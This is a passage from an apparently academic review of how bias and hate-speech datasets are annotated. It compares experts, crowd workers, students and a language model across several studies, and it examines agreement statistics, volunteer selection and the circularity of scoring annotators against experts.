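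A κ of 0.47 is higher than the Dutch 0.35, but it hides how the votes fell. Of the 30,000 individual answers, 5,600 were "misogynistic", and at least one annotator gave that answer for 3,159 passages. These figures and κ are enough to estimate the votes, if we count any "unclear" answers as "no":

| Annotators who answered "misogynistic" | Passages (estimated) |
|---|---|
| All three | 760 |
| Two | 930 |
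| One | 1,470 |
| None | 6,840 |

Sheppard and colleagues label a passage misogynistic if at least one annotator does. As a result, almost half of the passages with that label were marked misogynistic by one annotator and not by the other two. A majority vote would have reduced the share of passages labelled misogynistic from 32% to about 17%.

They chose the rule so that a majority could not override a minority on subtle cases. That is reasonable, since one reader may notice subtle misogyny that two others miss. But the rule gives a careless annotator's lone vote the same weight as a perceptive one's, and adding a fourth annotator could raise the number of passages labelled misogynistic but never lower it. It would help to know whether the lone votes came mainly from the gender-studies annotators, which would suggest that they saw something the linguists had not learned to see. The annotators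 could also discuss confusing passages online, so the agreement score of 0.47 may overstate how much they agreed independently.

### When experts depart from the guidelines

Havens and colleagues gave their annotators a harder task. The corpus contains 24,474 sentences of catalogue descriptions, some more than a century old. Some of the 11 labels mark gendered words, such as "he" or "Lady", which are not biased in themselves. Others mark bias: "stereotype", "generalization" (using a gendered term for a mixed group) and "omission", as when a description of a group portrait names three artists but identifies a woman only as Picasso's "mistress".

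Archivists' professional experience helped most clearly before the labelling began. In group interviews, archivists told Havens and colleagues that they often found bias in how little the catalogue recorded about women. The team therefore added an "omission" label, which became the most common of the labels that depend on social context.

To measure agreement, Havens and colleagues used F1, which ignores passages that neither annotator marked:

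F1 = (2 × marked by both) / (2 × marked by both + marked by only one)

A score of 1 means that two annotators marked exactly the same passages. Unlike κ, F1 has no correction for chance. The scores for pairs of annotators varied widely:

| Label | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Gendered role | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| Omission | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Stereotype | 0.24 to 0.57 |
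| Generalization | 0.07 to 0.56 |

The scores in the first two rows are higher than they should be, because a program had already marked pronouns and roles and the annotators only corrected its mistakes. The lowest score for "stereotype" comes from two of the hired annotators. Both marked the same 34 passages, but one marked 161 more that the other didn't, and the other marked 60 more alone.

An expert may depart from the guidelines because she brings ideas of her own. The guidelines reserve the label "empowering" for reclaimed insults, as when people call themselves queer with pride. One annotator instead used it 80 times for other things, including honours held by women. She marked men's honours as stereotypes because the catalogue focused on achievements in fields that men had dominated. This is a thoughtful criticism of the catalogue, but she had been asked to apply a different definition.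 She also read "omission" more narrowly than her colleagues. She did not count a shortened name as an omission if the person's full name appeared anywhere in the collection's descriptions, while the others looked only at the description in front of them. A crowd worker with no views on archives might have followed the written rule more closely.

To build the final dataset, the team used the majority label for names and gendered words when three people had labelled the same text. For stereotypes and omissions, it kept everyone's labels except obvious mistakes. While merging the labels, the team also revised the definition of "generalization", because annotators had confused it with "gendered role". The annotators had worked from the earlier definition, so their generalization labels match the final ones poorly, with F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.37.

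The lead annotator had the most influence. She hired the other four, labelled in every category and checked the results. In the files she labelled, 83% of the final "omission" labels match hers.

### Medical knowledge and medical bias

BRICC covers two years of teaching material, about 12,600 pages, from the University of Washington's medical school. Salavati and colleagues write that "medical experts" annotated it, and later specify that the annotators were at least at the level of a fourth-year medical student. An earlier paper, *Towards Detecting Cascades of Biased Medical Claims on Twitter* (2023), used 224 of the project's excerpts and describes their annotators as medical students. The two descriptions are compatible, but nobody outside the project can tell how many labels came from students and how many from qualified doctors.

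This matters because many of the judgements depend on medical facts. One excerpt says that when anyone over 40 starts having trouble swallowing solid food, doctors should assume oesophageal cancer until they have ruled it out. The project marked it as biased or potentially biased with respect to age, and the annotator asked, "[I]s this a medical fact regarding this age group?" A specialist in digestive diseases could have answered. In another case, an annotator objected to a question about whether a patient's fellow travellers had fallen ill in Brazil, because the case study gave Brazil no significance. A specialist in infections might well want to know where the group had been.

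Roberto Montenegro, a physician with expertise in sociology and race relations in medicine, drafted the guidelines, trained the annotators thoroughly and revised the manual with them. At least two people, and often four or more, reviewed each piece of content and then discussed it until they agreed, so there are no independent labels from which to calculate an agreement score. The annotators' shared training is another reason to be cautious about their consensus.

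Even the definition of the middle category seems to have changed. Salavati and colleagues use "potential bias" for a claim that would be acceptable with proper evidence and a citation. *A Systematic Approach to Unveiling the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*, an undated poster by Gonzalez, Chung and colleagues about the same project, uses the term for any statement that may need further review. Its example is "You are working at a medical clinic in a remote community in Nepal." That sentence does not fit the first definition, because it makes no medical claim that a citation could support.

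The annotators failed to reach consensus on 73 excerpts. Salavati and colleagues put this at 5.8% of the annotated samples, but it is 1.8% of the 4,105 excerpts they report. When they prepared the data for training software, they counted "bias", "potential bias" and "review" all as biased, so excerpts that divided the experts became positive examples. They preferred false alarms to missed cases because a human expert will check everything the software flags. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but a "biased" label in this dataset often means only that someone should check the excerpt again.

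### Computer scientists reading historical texts

Jain and colleagues wanted to trace how the words "abnormal", "blind", "cripple" and "demented" changed in texts from the 1860s to the 1980s. Five researchers tried a first version of the protocol, which offered a choice between "derogatory" and "not derogatory". They found this too crude, and also found that "downie", one of the original terms, was usually a surname. In the second version, groups of three judged whether each use was a formal diagnosis or everyday language, how offensive it was on a five-point scale, and whether it referred to a cognitive, sensory or physical disability.

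Agreement was poor. On offensiveness, Fleiss' κ was 0.24 for "blind" and −0.13 for "cripple". The one perfect score, on the type of disability in sentences with "demented", reflects Jain and colleagues' decision to enter 1.00 whenever all the annotators used a single label throughout. κ is undefined in such cases because chance agreement is also perfect. The rare-label effect probably also explains the κ of −0.15 on the type of disability for "blind", since most answers there were "sensory".

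The offensiveness ratings for "demented" show another kind of disagreement. κ was 0.02, but the average rank correlation between annotators was 0.52, so they ranked the sentences in a broadly similar order but disagreed about where each belonged on the scale. Clearer descriptions of the five points might reduce this disagreement. For "cripple", the rank correlation was 0.02, so the annotators did not even agree about which uses were more offensive.

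The guidelines did not make clear whether to judge only the sentence with the term or the whole passage, and annotators differed over how far to apply modern standards to old texts. One sentence described how "so-called 'cripples'" lived in a separate wing of an institution. One annotator called the term mildly pejorative, another called it neutral because it reflected the norms of the time, and the third took a position in between. Jain and colleagues kept these differences because they had chosen descriptive annotation. But some of the differences are about which question to answer, so they don't show how people judge the word.

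Other difficulties arose because the annotators lacked specialist knowledge. They were unsure whether epilepsy was "cognitive" or "sensory". A clinician could have told them before they started that it is a neurological condition that fits neither label well. One annotator thought that slurs had "only appeared recently", which a historian of the language could have checked. Jain and colleagues recommend including people with lived experience of disability in future. That would help in judging how the words feel today, but judging what a doctor meant by "demented" in the 1880s also takes historical and medical knowledge.

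### A failed dataset from New Zealand

Yogarajan and colleagues set out to build a benchmark for bias in language models towards Māori, Pacific people and New Zealanders of European descent (Pākehā). They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue openings such as "The Māori person worked as". Three annotators then judged the "regard" of each text, or how favourably it portrayed the person's group. All three gave the same answer for 96 of the 285 texts (34%). They would have agreed on about 6% if they had chosen among the four labels at random, so they were not merely guessing, but two thirds of the texts had no agreed label.

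The instructions were one cause. Their two examples described one person as kind-hearted and always helpful and another as "a major bully", but the real texts were rarely so simple. In one text, people call a Pākehā person "very nice", but the family has also been in contact with the police since an unexplained incident. The definition gives no guidance on which detail should determine the label.

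The texts themselves were another. GPT-2's writing was often incoherent. In one story, a Māori nurse "had to move to New Zealand", and the narration then switched to the first person. Readers couldn't look up the background, as they could with a puzzling government document, because the events weren't real.

The labels also did not match what Yogarajan and colleagues wanted to measure, which was bias that would show up as a difference between groups across many texts. A single text can portray somebody badly without being biased, yet the annotators also had to distinguish low social status from bias in single texts, and they largely failed to do so consistently. They agreed most easily on plain cases. All three marked 41 texts as negative, 25 of them because of a connection with crime. The 96 agreed texts are therefore an easy subset, and a benchmark made from them would miss the subtler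 stereotypes.

Yogarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that personal definitions of bias differ greatly, even among three university-educated men of similar age. They may be right, but with instructions this short, annotators who shared a definition of bias could have produced the same scores because they had no rule for mixed cases. The annotators worked independently, as they should at first, but discussing a few dozen disputed texts afterwards would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

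### Who volunteers and who stays

When annotation is voluntary, the pool of annotators depends on who offers to take part as well as on whom the team accepts. None of these five teams compared volunteers with paid annotators or measured how people who volunteered differed from those who did not, so the effects on labels described here are inferences.

Two dataset reports give some direct evidence about who volunteers. Havens and colleagues wanted more gender diversity but were limited by their timetable and by who answered their advertisement, and all five of their annotators were women. Sheppard and colleagues set no demographic limits beyond location and fluent English, and only one of their ten annotators identified as male. Both teams paid well, so self-selection also occurs in paid work.

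An invented example shows how volunteering could shift the labels. Suppose a ministry has 100 employees. Twenty care strongly about inclusive language and would mark 40% of a set of sentences as biased, while the other 80 would mark 20%. Half of the first group volunteers but only a tenth of the second, which gives 10 volunteers from the first group and 8 from the second.

| Who does the labelling | Share of labels that are "biased" |
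|---|---|
| All 100 employees | 24% |
| The 18 volunteers, with equal workloads | 31% |
| The same volunteers, if the committed ones each label three times as much | 36% |

The base rate rises by half, from 24% to 36%, although nobody has changed their mind. The higher rate isn't necessarily worse, since the committed employees may notice bias that others overlook. Commitment could also lower the rate if people who know the subject well are slower to call a sentence biased. The effect of selecting by availability is even harder to predict, because volunteers who have a free afternoon may be junior, part-time or less busy, and there is no obvious reason why any of these should make them stricter.

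Dropout works in a similar way. Only three of the seven people in the first Dutch session came back for the second. If the people who leave are the ones who doubt the definition, agreement among the rest will rise even though the labels are no better. Teams could check for this by comparing the early labels of people who left with those of people who stayed.

Upsetting material is one likely reason annotators leave. Sheppard and colleagues offered mental-health resources, regular check-ins and private meetings to their annotators, who reported coping well. In a survey, seven out of ten rated their comfort with the task at 4 or 5 out of 5. Sheppard and colleagues don't report the other three ratings, which matter most here. The people most hurt by a text may be the best placed to recognise the harm, so if they leave, fewer texts could be labelled harmful, and the most determined annotators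 could be left to label the rest.

Pay affects who can afford to volunteer. Havens and colleagues' four hired annotators each worked 72 hours over eight weeks, at almost twice the British minimum wage. Few people with a second job or small children could give that much time unpaid. Pay probably also attracts people who are less devoted to the cause, which would widen the range of views but might bring in some who care less about doing the job carefully. Paid work is still voluntary if people choose it freely, but a student or junior researcher may not feel free to refuse a supervisor who asks for unpaid help. Salavati and colleagues don't mention pay, but they warn against adding to the "minority tax", the extra work that institutions expect from under-represented staff. A project that seeks annotators with lived experience but doesn't pay them is likely to add to that work.

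### Lived experience as expertise

The best argument for treating lived experience as expertise is that some harms are hard for people outside the affected group to see. Jain and colleagues note that judgements of offensiveness vary with the annotator's background and relationship to the group. If a label is meant to record whether a word demeans disabled people, their reactions are part of what it measures, and leaving them out makes it less valid even if the other annotators agree.

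One objection is that no member speaks for the whole group. Disabled people disagree about whether "blind person" or "person who is blind" is more respectful, so one annotator could report only one side. The New Zealand study had a single Māori annotator, so we can't tell a Māori reading of the texts from one man's reading. The two other annotators could also outvote him every time under a majority rule. With several Māori annotators, the study could have shown where they agreed with one another and differed from everyone else.

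Shared identity doesn't guarantee shared judgement or complete coverage either. The three women who labelled stereotypes in the Edinburgh catalogue often disagreed about them. None of the annotators used the label for non-binary people. Havens and colleagues do not conclude that the archive contains no non-binary people, because the annotators had only the pronouns, titles and roles in each description to guide them. A non-binary annotator might have suggested other clues to look for, but could not have recovered information that the cataloguers never wrote down.

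A second objection concerns the annotators' commitment more than their identity. A team that recruits people because they already care about a form of bias also recruits their view of it. Havens and colleagues accept this openly. They argue that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and they wanted women's labels to challenge descriptions written from a male point of view. This is partly persuasive, since people with no interest in the subject also have a viewpoint, and three men with master's degrees were hardly neutral. But the argument only supports labels that openly represent a perspective, and doesn't justify presenting them as the single correct answer, especially to someone whose writing the software will later flag.

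The two objections therefore apply most strongly to a dataset that merges everyone's labels into one. Havens and colleagues plan to publish each annotator's labels alongside the merged set, so other researchers can see who disagreed and train a separate model on each person's labels. Lived experience is probably most valuable earlier, when a team is still deciding what to count as harm. The Edinburgh archivists drew on their professional experience to contribute "omission" at that stage, and nobody had to treat any one archivist's judgement of a sentence as final.

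## Comparisons of experts and other annotators on the same texts

The Dutch civil servants and the Edinburgh doctoral students worked on different texts, so differences between their labels could come from the texts or the annotators. The four comparisons below avoid this problem because two kinds of annotators labelled the same texts. The experts marked less harm than the other group in two comparisons and more in the other two, but in all four the groups differed in more than expertise.

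### Activists and crowd workers

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) recruited feminist and anti-racism activists to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Crowd workers on CrowdFlower, whom Waseem did not screen, then labelled the same tweets.

| Source of the labels | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
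| Crowd workers, majority vote | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 71.9% |
| Crowd workers, unanimous tweets only | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 85.2% |

The crowd's majority vote marked 26% of the tweets as some kind of hate speech, while the activists marked 15%. The two gave the same label to about 76% of the tweets, which is low agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.34).

The crowd workers agreed with one another (κ = 0.57) more than with the activists. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so if the workers had shared the activists' view of hate speech and merely applied it carelessly, their majority should have matched the activists at least as well as the workers matched one another. The workers probably had a different idea of hate speech. The other possibility is that the activists were inconsistent, but nobody can check this because Waseem merged their labels to protect their privacy.

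The instructions may have contributed, because Waseem gave the activists a list of tests for hate speech from an earlier dataset but doesn't mention giving it to the crowd workers. A worker without the list might count any rude remark about a woman as sexism.

On tweets where the crowd was unanimous, κ with the activists rose to 0.70. Waseem therefore suggests that experts could concentrate on the tweets that divide the crowd. This would save a lot of expert time, but experts would never see a mistake that all the crowd workers shared. The unanimous tweets are also the easy ones, and the whole set was easier than it might have been because activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd never saw those.

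Waseem then trained simple classifiers on each group's labels and tested them on other tweets labelled by the same group. The best single-feature models reached a weighted F1 of 91.6 on the activists' labels and 86.5 on the crowd's, and Waseem concludes that expert labels produce better systems. However, the activists used "neither" more often, so a program that gave every tweet that label would score 77.8 on their labels and only 70.8 on the crowd's. The crowd-trained model improved more over these baselines (15.6 points against 13.8), although the activist-trained one eliminated a larger share of the wrong answers (54% against 44%). The activists' labels may be somewhat easier to learn, but these scores don't show whether they are more accurate, because Waseem tested each model only on labels from the group that trained it.

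Knowledge of the subject did not guarantee agreement either. Waseem and Dirk Hovy had themselves labelled 2,876 of the same tweets for the earlier dataset, and the mean κ between their labels and the new ones was 0.14. The rare-label effect explains part of the low agreement, since Waseem and Hovy had marked only 96 of the shared tweets as hate speech. But in most of the disagreements, they had seen hate speech where the new annotators saw none. Waseem suspects that the earlier labels reflect the personal bias of the two people who assigned them.

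### Trained students and crowd workers

In 2021, a media bias research group paid American crowd workers to label 1,700 sentences from US news articles (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021, *MBIC*). Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022, *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*) then had eight people whom they call experts label the same sentences.

| | MBIC | BABE |
|---|---|---|
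| Annotators | 784 crowd workers | 8 master's students |
| Sentences per person | 20 | At least 1,700 |
| Labels per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Preparation | Instructions, examples and one control question | Longer guidelines and three weeks of weekly discussions |
| Incentive | Small bonuses and penalties for highlighted words | About €15 an hour, with instructions not to rush |
| Agreement (α) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
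| Majority label "biased" | 59.88% | 43.88% |
| Majority label "not biased" | 31.35% | 47.05% |
| No majority | 8.76% | 9.05% |

If about half of the individual labels were "biased", these α values mean that two students gave the same label about 70% of the time and two crowd workers about 60%. The students were also less likely to call a sentence biased.

Spinde and colleagues attribute the improvement to domain knowledge and training. They define an expert as someone with at least six months' experience of media bias and enough training to identify biased wording reliably. But the students, who came from subjects such as computer science and psychology, gained at least some of that experience from the project's own guidelines. Because their expertise came partly from the training, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

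The groups differed in other ways that could affect agreement. The students came from the top fifth of their programmes. They also had far more practice, since each labelled at least 1,700 sentences, compared with 20 for each crowd worker. The students discussed their labels weekly for the first three weeks. They handed in their work before each meeting, which kept that week's labels independent, but by the third week they had heard one another's reasoning several times. The team kept labels only if the annotator could explain them, and discarded all of one person's labels for this reason. If those labels were also unusual, removing them raised α.

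The crowd workers' bonus may have affected the share of "biased" labels. Workers earned extra for each highlighted word that at least one other worker also chose, and lost money for words nobody else chose. A worker who highlighted nothing could not earn the bonus. Workers highlighted words before labelling the sentence, so someone who had just picked out a suspicious word may have been more inclined to call the whole sentence biased.

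The written rules could also explain why the students marked fewer sentences. A surviving early version, the Media Bias Project's *Annotation Manual Expert Dataset*, has a section on what *not* to label. A word isn't biased merely because its topic is controversial, so "abortion" is acceptable but "abortionist" is not. A false or unproven claim isn't necessarily biased either. Anyone who follows these exclusions will use the label less often, even if they know nothing about the media.

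Some of the manual's examples show how experts could agree and still miss bias. In one, a television host notes that a "flood of foreign graduates" has suppressed American graduates' salaries. The Media Bias Project tells annotators that this isn't media bias, although a page earlier the project lists a sentence about a "massive wave of migrants" as an example of bias. The Dutch team treats "a large influx of refugees" as biased, so an expert trained on the Dutch guidelines might well label the sentence about graduates as biased too.

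In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021) had workers on another platform, Prolific, relabel 100 of the sentences. Their agreement was α = 0.144, compared with 0.101 for the original crowd labels. Two annotators who worked on media bias and had the detailed manual reached 0.419 on all 1,700 sentences. Changing the source of crowd workers therefore made little difference to agreement, which rose sharply only when the people and the instructions changed together. Spinde and colleagues explain the crowd's poor result by a lack of time and a lack of understanding.

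### Students, crowd workers and a language model

In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had three kinds of annotators label 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The "domain experts" were ten communication and digital media students. A companion paper, *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024), more accurately calls them "trained annotators". The students studied a list of six kinds of harm, with examples, before and during the labelling. The other annotators were 544 crowd workers and GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed.

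| | Students | Crowd workers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each video got its label | Usually one student | Majority of three workers | Majority of three runs |
| Harmful | 77.8% | 65.2% | 54.0% |
| Harmless | 17.0% | 22.6% | 40.3% |
| Reported consistency | 0.88 (raw agreement) | α = 0.21 | α = 0.78 |

(The remaining videos were unavailable or had no majority label.)

The consistency scores are not comparable. The students' 0.88 is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high because they called most videos harmful. If the doubly labelled videos had the same mix of labels as the rest, κ would be about 0.59. The model's 0.78 comes from running the same model three times with the same prompt, so it measures the model's consistency with itself rather than agreement between annotators with different views.

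Jo and Wojcieszak treat the students' labels as correct and score the others against them, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70 and the crowd scored 0.52, so the crowd's labels predicted the students' labels for the videos only slightly better than guessing.

Carelessness may be one reason, since workers earned $2 for 25 videos and typically spent about 44 seconds on each. The definition of harm is also unusual, as it counts online gameplay as an "addictive" harm and exaggerated titles as "clickbait" harm. A sensible person could call an ordinary gaming video harmless, while a student who had learned the list of harms would have to call it harmful. The model had the list in its prompt, which could explain some of its advantage over the crowd.

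The dataset also provides "ground truth" labels for videos on which the annotators agree. All three groups agreed on "harmful" for 26.3% of the videos, but they would have done so for about 27% if they had labelled independently at the rates in the table. At least two groups agreed on "harmful" for 72.2%, against an expected 73%. The size of the "harmful" set is therefore no evidence that its labels are right. The groups agreed on harmless videos more often than chance predicts, but all three agreed on only 589 of these.

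### Community members and social work students

The strongest case for expertise comes from a Chicago study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019). It covered 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected, directly or through others, to a teenage gang member. Annotators marked each tweet for aggression, loss (such as grief) and substance use.

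The domain experts were a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for a local violence prevention organisation. Both were African American and active on Twitter. The researchers showed them how to use the software but taught them no definitions, because they wanted to learn the definitions from the experts.

The other two annotators were master's students in social work, one African American and one white. They learned about local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and received feedback on 100 practice posts. These students would have counted as experts by the standards of BABE or MetaHarm.

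| | Students | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets marked as aggression | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Tweets on which the pair disagreed about aggression | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| Correlation between the pair on aggression | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between the pair on loss | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between the pair on substance use | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The students disagreed less often about aggression because they rarely used the label. The correlation, which a rare label inflates less easily, shows that the experts were much more consistent about *which* tweets were aggressive. The students had far more training, so training cannot explain the experts' advantage.

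Hand gestures caused much of the disagreement between the experts and the students. The experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. When an image contained a hand gesture, the two groups disagreed about aggression 42% of the time, compared with 19% overall. Gestures did not make the students disagree with each other, because neither student attached much significance to them. Hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would have lacked the same knowledge.

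In interviews, the experts also recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison and a drawing of several faces as a memorial to local rappers who had been killed. A better definition of "loss" would not have given outsiders this knowledge. Still, the groups' combined labels for loss correlated at 0.84, so local knowledge made little difference to how most tweets about grief were labelled.

The study has only two annotators in each group, and the two experts differed by seven percentage points in how often they used the aggression label. They also admitted that some of their labels were mistakes. Their explanations show why they read a gesture as a threat, but the researchers did not ask the young people who posted the images what they had meant.

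### Why experts are sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient

| Material | People called experts | Comparison group | Marked by experts | Marked by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, for hate speech | Activists | Crowd workers | 15% | 26% |
| News sentences, for bias | Trained master's students | Crowd workers | 44% | 60% |
| YouTube videos, for harm | Trained communication students | Crowd workers | 78% | 65% |
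| Chicago tweets, for aggression | Community member and outreach worker | Trained social work students | 13% and 20% | 3% and 5% |

These figures don't show that experts are generally more sensitive to harm, or more cautious about seeing it. In the two studies with trained students, the direction of the difference fits the written definition. The media-bias manual lists exclusions, and the students who used it marked less than the crowd. Students marked more with the YouTube list, which includes things that many people consider harmless. In Chicago, the experts marked more because they recognised signs that the students did not know, and perhaps also because they had more to fear from missing a threat.

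### Are experts neutral?

BABE's definition of an expert requires a politically neutral viewpoint. Spinde and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot guarantee this and assume that experts can largely set their politics aside. That assumption is worth testing because in MBIC, their earlier crowdsourced dataset, workers with similar political views agreed more with one another, especially liberals. If BABE's eight student annotators had similar politics, they might have agreed more than MBIC's 784 politically varied American workers even without training.

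Patton and colleagues do not claim that either group was neutral. They suggest that the domain experts may have marked more aggression because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have avoided the label because they did not want to reinforce stereotypes about young Black people. Both concerns are reasonable, and either could change how an annotator labels a text without changing how they read it.

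Beliefs can have a large effect when people give their own opinions. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then measured their attitudes. The following correlations are for posts with anti-Black content:

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with rating posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
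| Conservative | −0.44 |
| Thinks hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |

Participants' scores on the racist-beliefs scale accounted for about a third of the variation in their average ratings. Race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

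Conservatives and people with traditional values, however, rated swearing as *more* offensive. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 participants, conservatives also gave posts in African American English higher ratings for offensiveness and racism. The effect of an annotator's politics therefore depends on what she is reading, so raising or lowering all her labels would not remove it.

None of these participants were experts, and Sap and colleagues deliberately gave them no definition of toxicity, so the study cannot show how much experts' beliefs would affect their labels when following detailed guidelines. Still, experts' attitudes probably have some effect. Activists, for example, are likely to hold strong beliefs about whether hate speech is harmful, which was one of the attitudes most closely linked to the labels in this study.

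In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) found that novices who saw a social group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about it. The researchers expected experts to focus instead on the usual targets of hate speech, which are groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. That focus might help experts find more hate speech, but they would still be treating groups differently.

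To study experts, Davani and colleagues compared the labels in the Gab Hate Corpus with stereotypes that language models had learned from ordinary text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the corpus as 27,665 social media posts with about three labels each from a pool of 18 annotators. The comparison can show whether experts as a group treat posts about some social groups differently, but not whether a particular expert's beliefs affected her labels, because the stereotype score for a social group is the same for every annotator. Asking the 18 annotators about their own stereotypes, as the researchers had asked the novices, would have tested this more directly.

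Crowd workers may sometimes be better than experts at setting their opinions aside. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine crowd workers about labelling hate speech. Most put the instructions ahead of their own values because a client could refuse to pay for work it disliked. One said that clients were "not looking for my opinion". Another considered the idea of hate speech thinly veiled censorship but would still label it as instructed. Exceptions included an experienced worker who thought his own judgement was part of what clients paid for. Experts usually have more reason to think this about their own judgement, as with the Edinburgh annotator who used "empowering" in her own way.

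### Scoring people against experts

Hettiachchi and colleagues also measured how accurately 109 crowd workers labelled misogynistic tweets, treating the research team's labels as correct. Two team members labelled tweets sent to seven public figures, and a third, an expert in discrimination and media law, decided the final labels. The test set had 140 tweets, 50 of which the team had labelled hateful. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as hateful or not, then another 15 using five types of hate speech.

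Workers labelled about 64% of the tweets correctly in the first round. But a worker who marked every tweet "not hateful" would have done as well, since the team had put 90 of the 140 tweets in that category. The workers found half of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 28% of the others as hateful.

Left-leaning workers were the most accurate, at 70.3%, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers and 57.5% for those in the centre. They also marked fewer tweets as hateful than right-leaning workers did (29% against 42%), which raises accuracy on a test where most of the correct answers are "no". If both groups had labelled at random at those rates, the left-leaning workers would still have scored about four points higher, roughly half of the actual gap.

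The other half may arise because left-leaning workers are better at recognising misogyny, or because they share more of the research team's assumptions about it. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because "accurate" here means only "agrees with the team". Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels aren't equivalent to the truth, but suggest that their findings could help researchers choose workers who will match experts. They also warn that choosing by demographics could add further bias. Selecting workers who match the experts would raise agreement with them, but the new labels would also contain more of the experts' mistakes.

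To illustrate the circularity, suppose that 30 of 100 sentences are biased. The experts find 20 but miss the 10 that leave out a group. Annotator C finds all 30, and Annotator D misses the same 10 as the experts.

| | Truly correct labels | "Accuracy" against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 100% |
| Annotator C | 100% | 90% |
| Annotator D | 90% | 100% |

The scoring method counts C's ten correct findings as false alarms, so it could never show that C was better than the experts, however many sentences they labelled. The same problem affects the students' labels in MetaHarm. Scores against experts are still useful if the aim is to reproduce the experts' policy on a larger scale, but they cannot justify the policy.

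Using a majority vote instead of an expert can still favour one group's judgements. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators with the majority in a dataset of positive and negative texts. About a third of its 1,481 annotators had a κ below 0.3 with the majority label. White annotators agreed with it slightly more than Black annotators did (an average κ of 0.42 against 0.37), though the ranges overlap heavily. Prabhakaran and colleagues also note that the "expert" who settles disputes is often one of the researchers, and that on subjective questions other annotators' views may be just as valuable.

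### How to separate expertise from training

The comparison between MBIC and BABE covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate expertise from preparation:

| | Short instructions, no training | Long guidelines and training |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | α = 0.21 | Not tested |
| Experts | Not tested | α = 0.39 |

The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from preparation. If crowd workers with the long guidelines and training had reached 0.36, preparation would account for most of the gap, but if they had reached only 0.24, expertise would look much more important. Training may also help experts more than other people, in which case the effect of expertise would depend on the instructions.

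A better experiment would start with people whose expertise predates the project, such as lawyers who handle discrimination cases or journalists with several years' experience. The comparison group should resemble them in age, education and politics. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so some differences between the groups would remain, but they can randomly assign instructions and training. Half of each group would get short instructions and half the full guidelines. Half of each of those subgroups would then practise with feedback. Comparing the resulting eight groups would let researchers separate the effect of the written rules from that of training.

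All annotators would label the same texts, with the same hourly pay and workload, and would not discuss them until they had submitted their labels. The team would decide in advance when to exclude an annotator and report the results with and without those exclusions. Each group would need considerably more than two people, or one unusually strict annotator's labels could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Reporting separate results for sentences with a prohibited term would also help, since experts should have little advantage there.

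Agreement alone would not show whether the experts or the other annotators were right. Researchers would also need a standard that neither set of annotators created. They could add pairs of sentences to the texts that differ in a single detail, such as which group of people they describe, and check whether annotators treat them consistently. For questions about intention, they could ask the writers, and for questions about offence, they could ask a broad sample of the people described. A separate panel could also judge the reasons annotators gave for disputed labels, without knowing which came from experts. Because the panel's members would have their own views, it should include people who disagree about the definition of bias.

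## Experiments that change the instructions

Researchers can randomly assign the instructions an annotator reads, although they can't randomly assign expertise. A dataset report covers one group of annotators working from one set of guidelines, so the Dutch team's κ of 0.35 could reflect its rule, its volunteers or its sentences. Nobody knows how the same 14 people would have labelled the same sentences under a different rule. Comparing the result with another team's dataset helps little, because the people and the texts differ as well.

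If annotators are randomly assigned to different guidelines, each group should get similar numbers of strict and lenient readers, conservatives and liberals, and people in a hurry. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but a significance test estimates how large a difference chance is likely to produce. If the groups label the same texts and their labels differ by more than that, the instructions are the likely cause, though the experiment doesn't show which group's labels are better.

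### A definition for half the readers

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) studied German tweets about the refugee crisis. Six of the researchers first labelled 541 tweets, two people to a tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was only α = 0.38.

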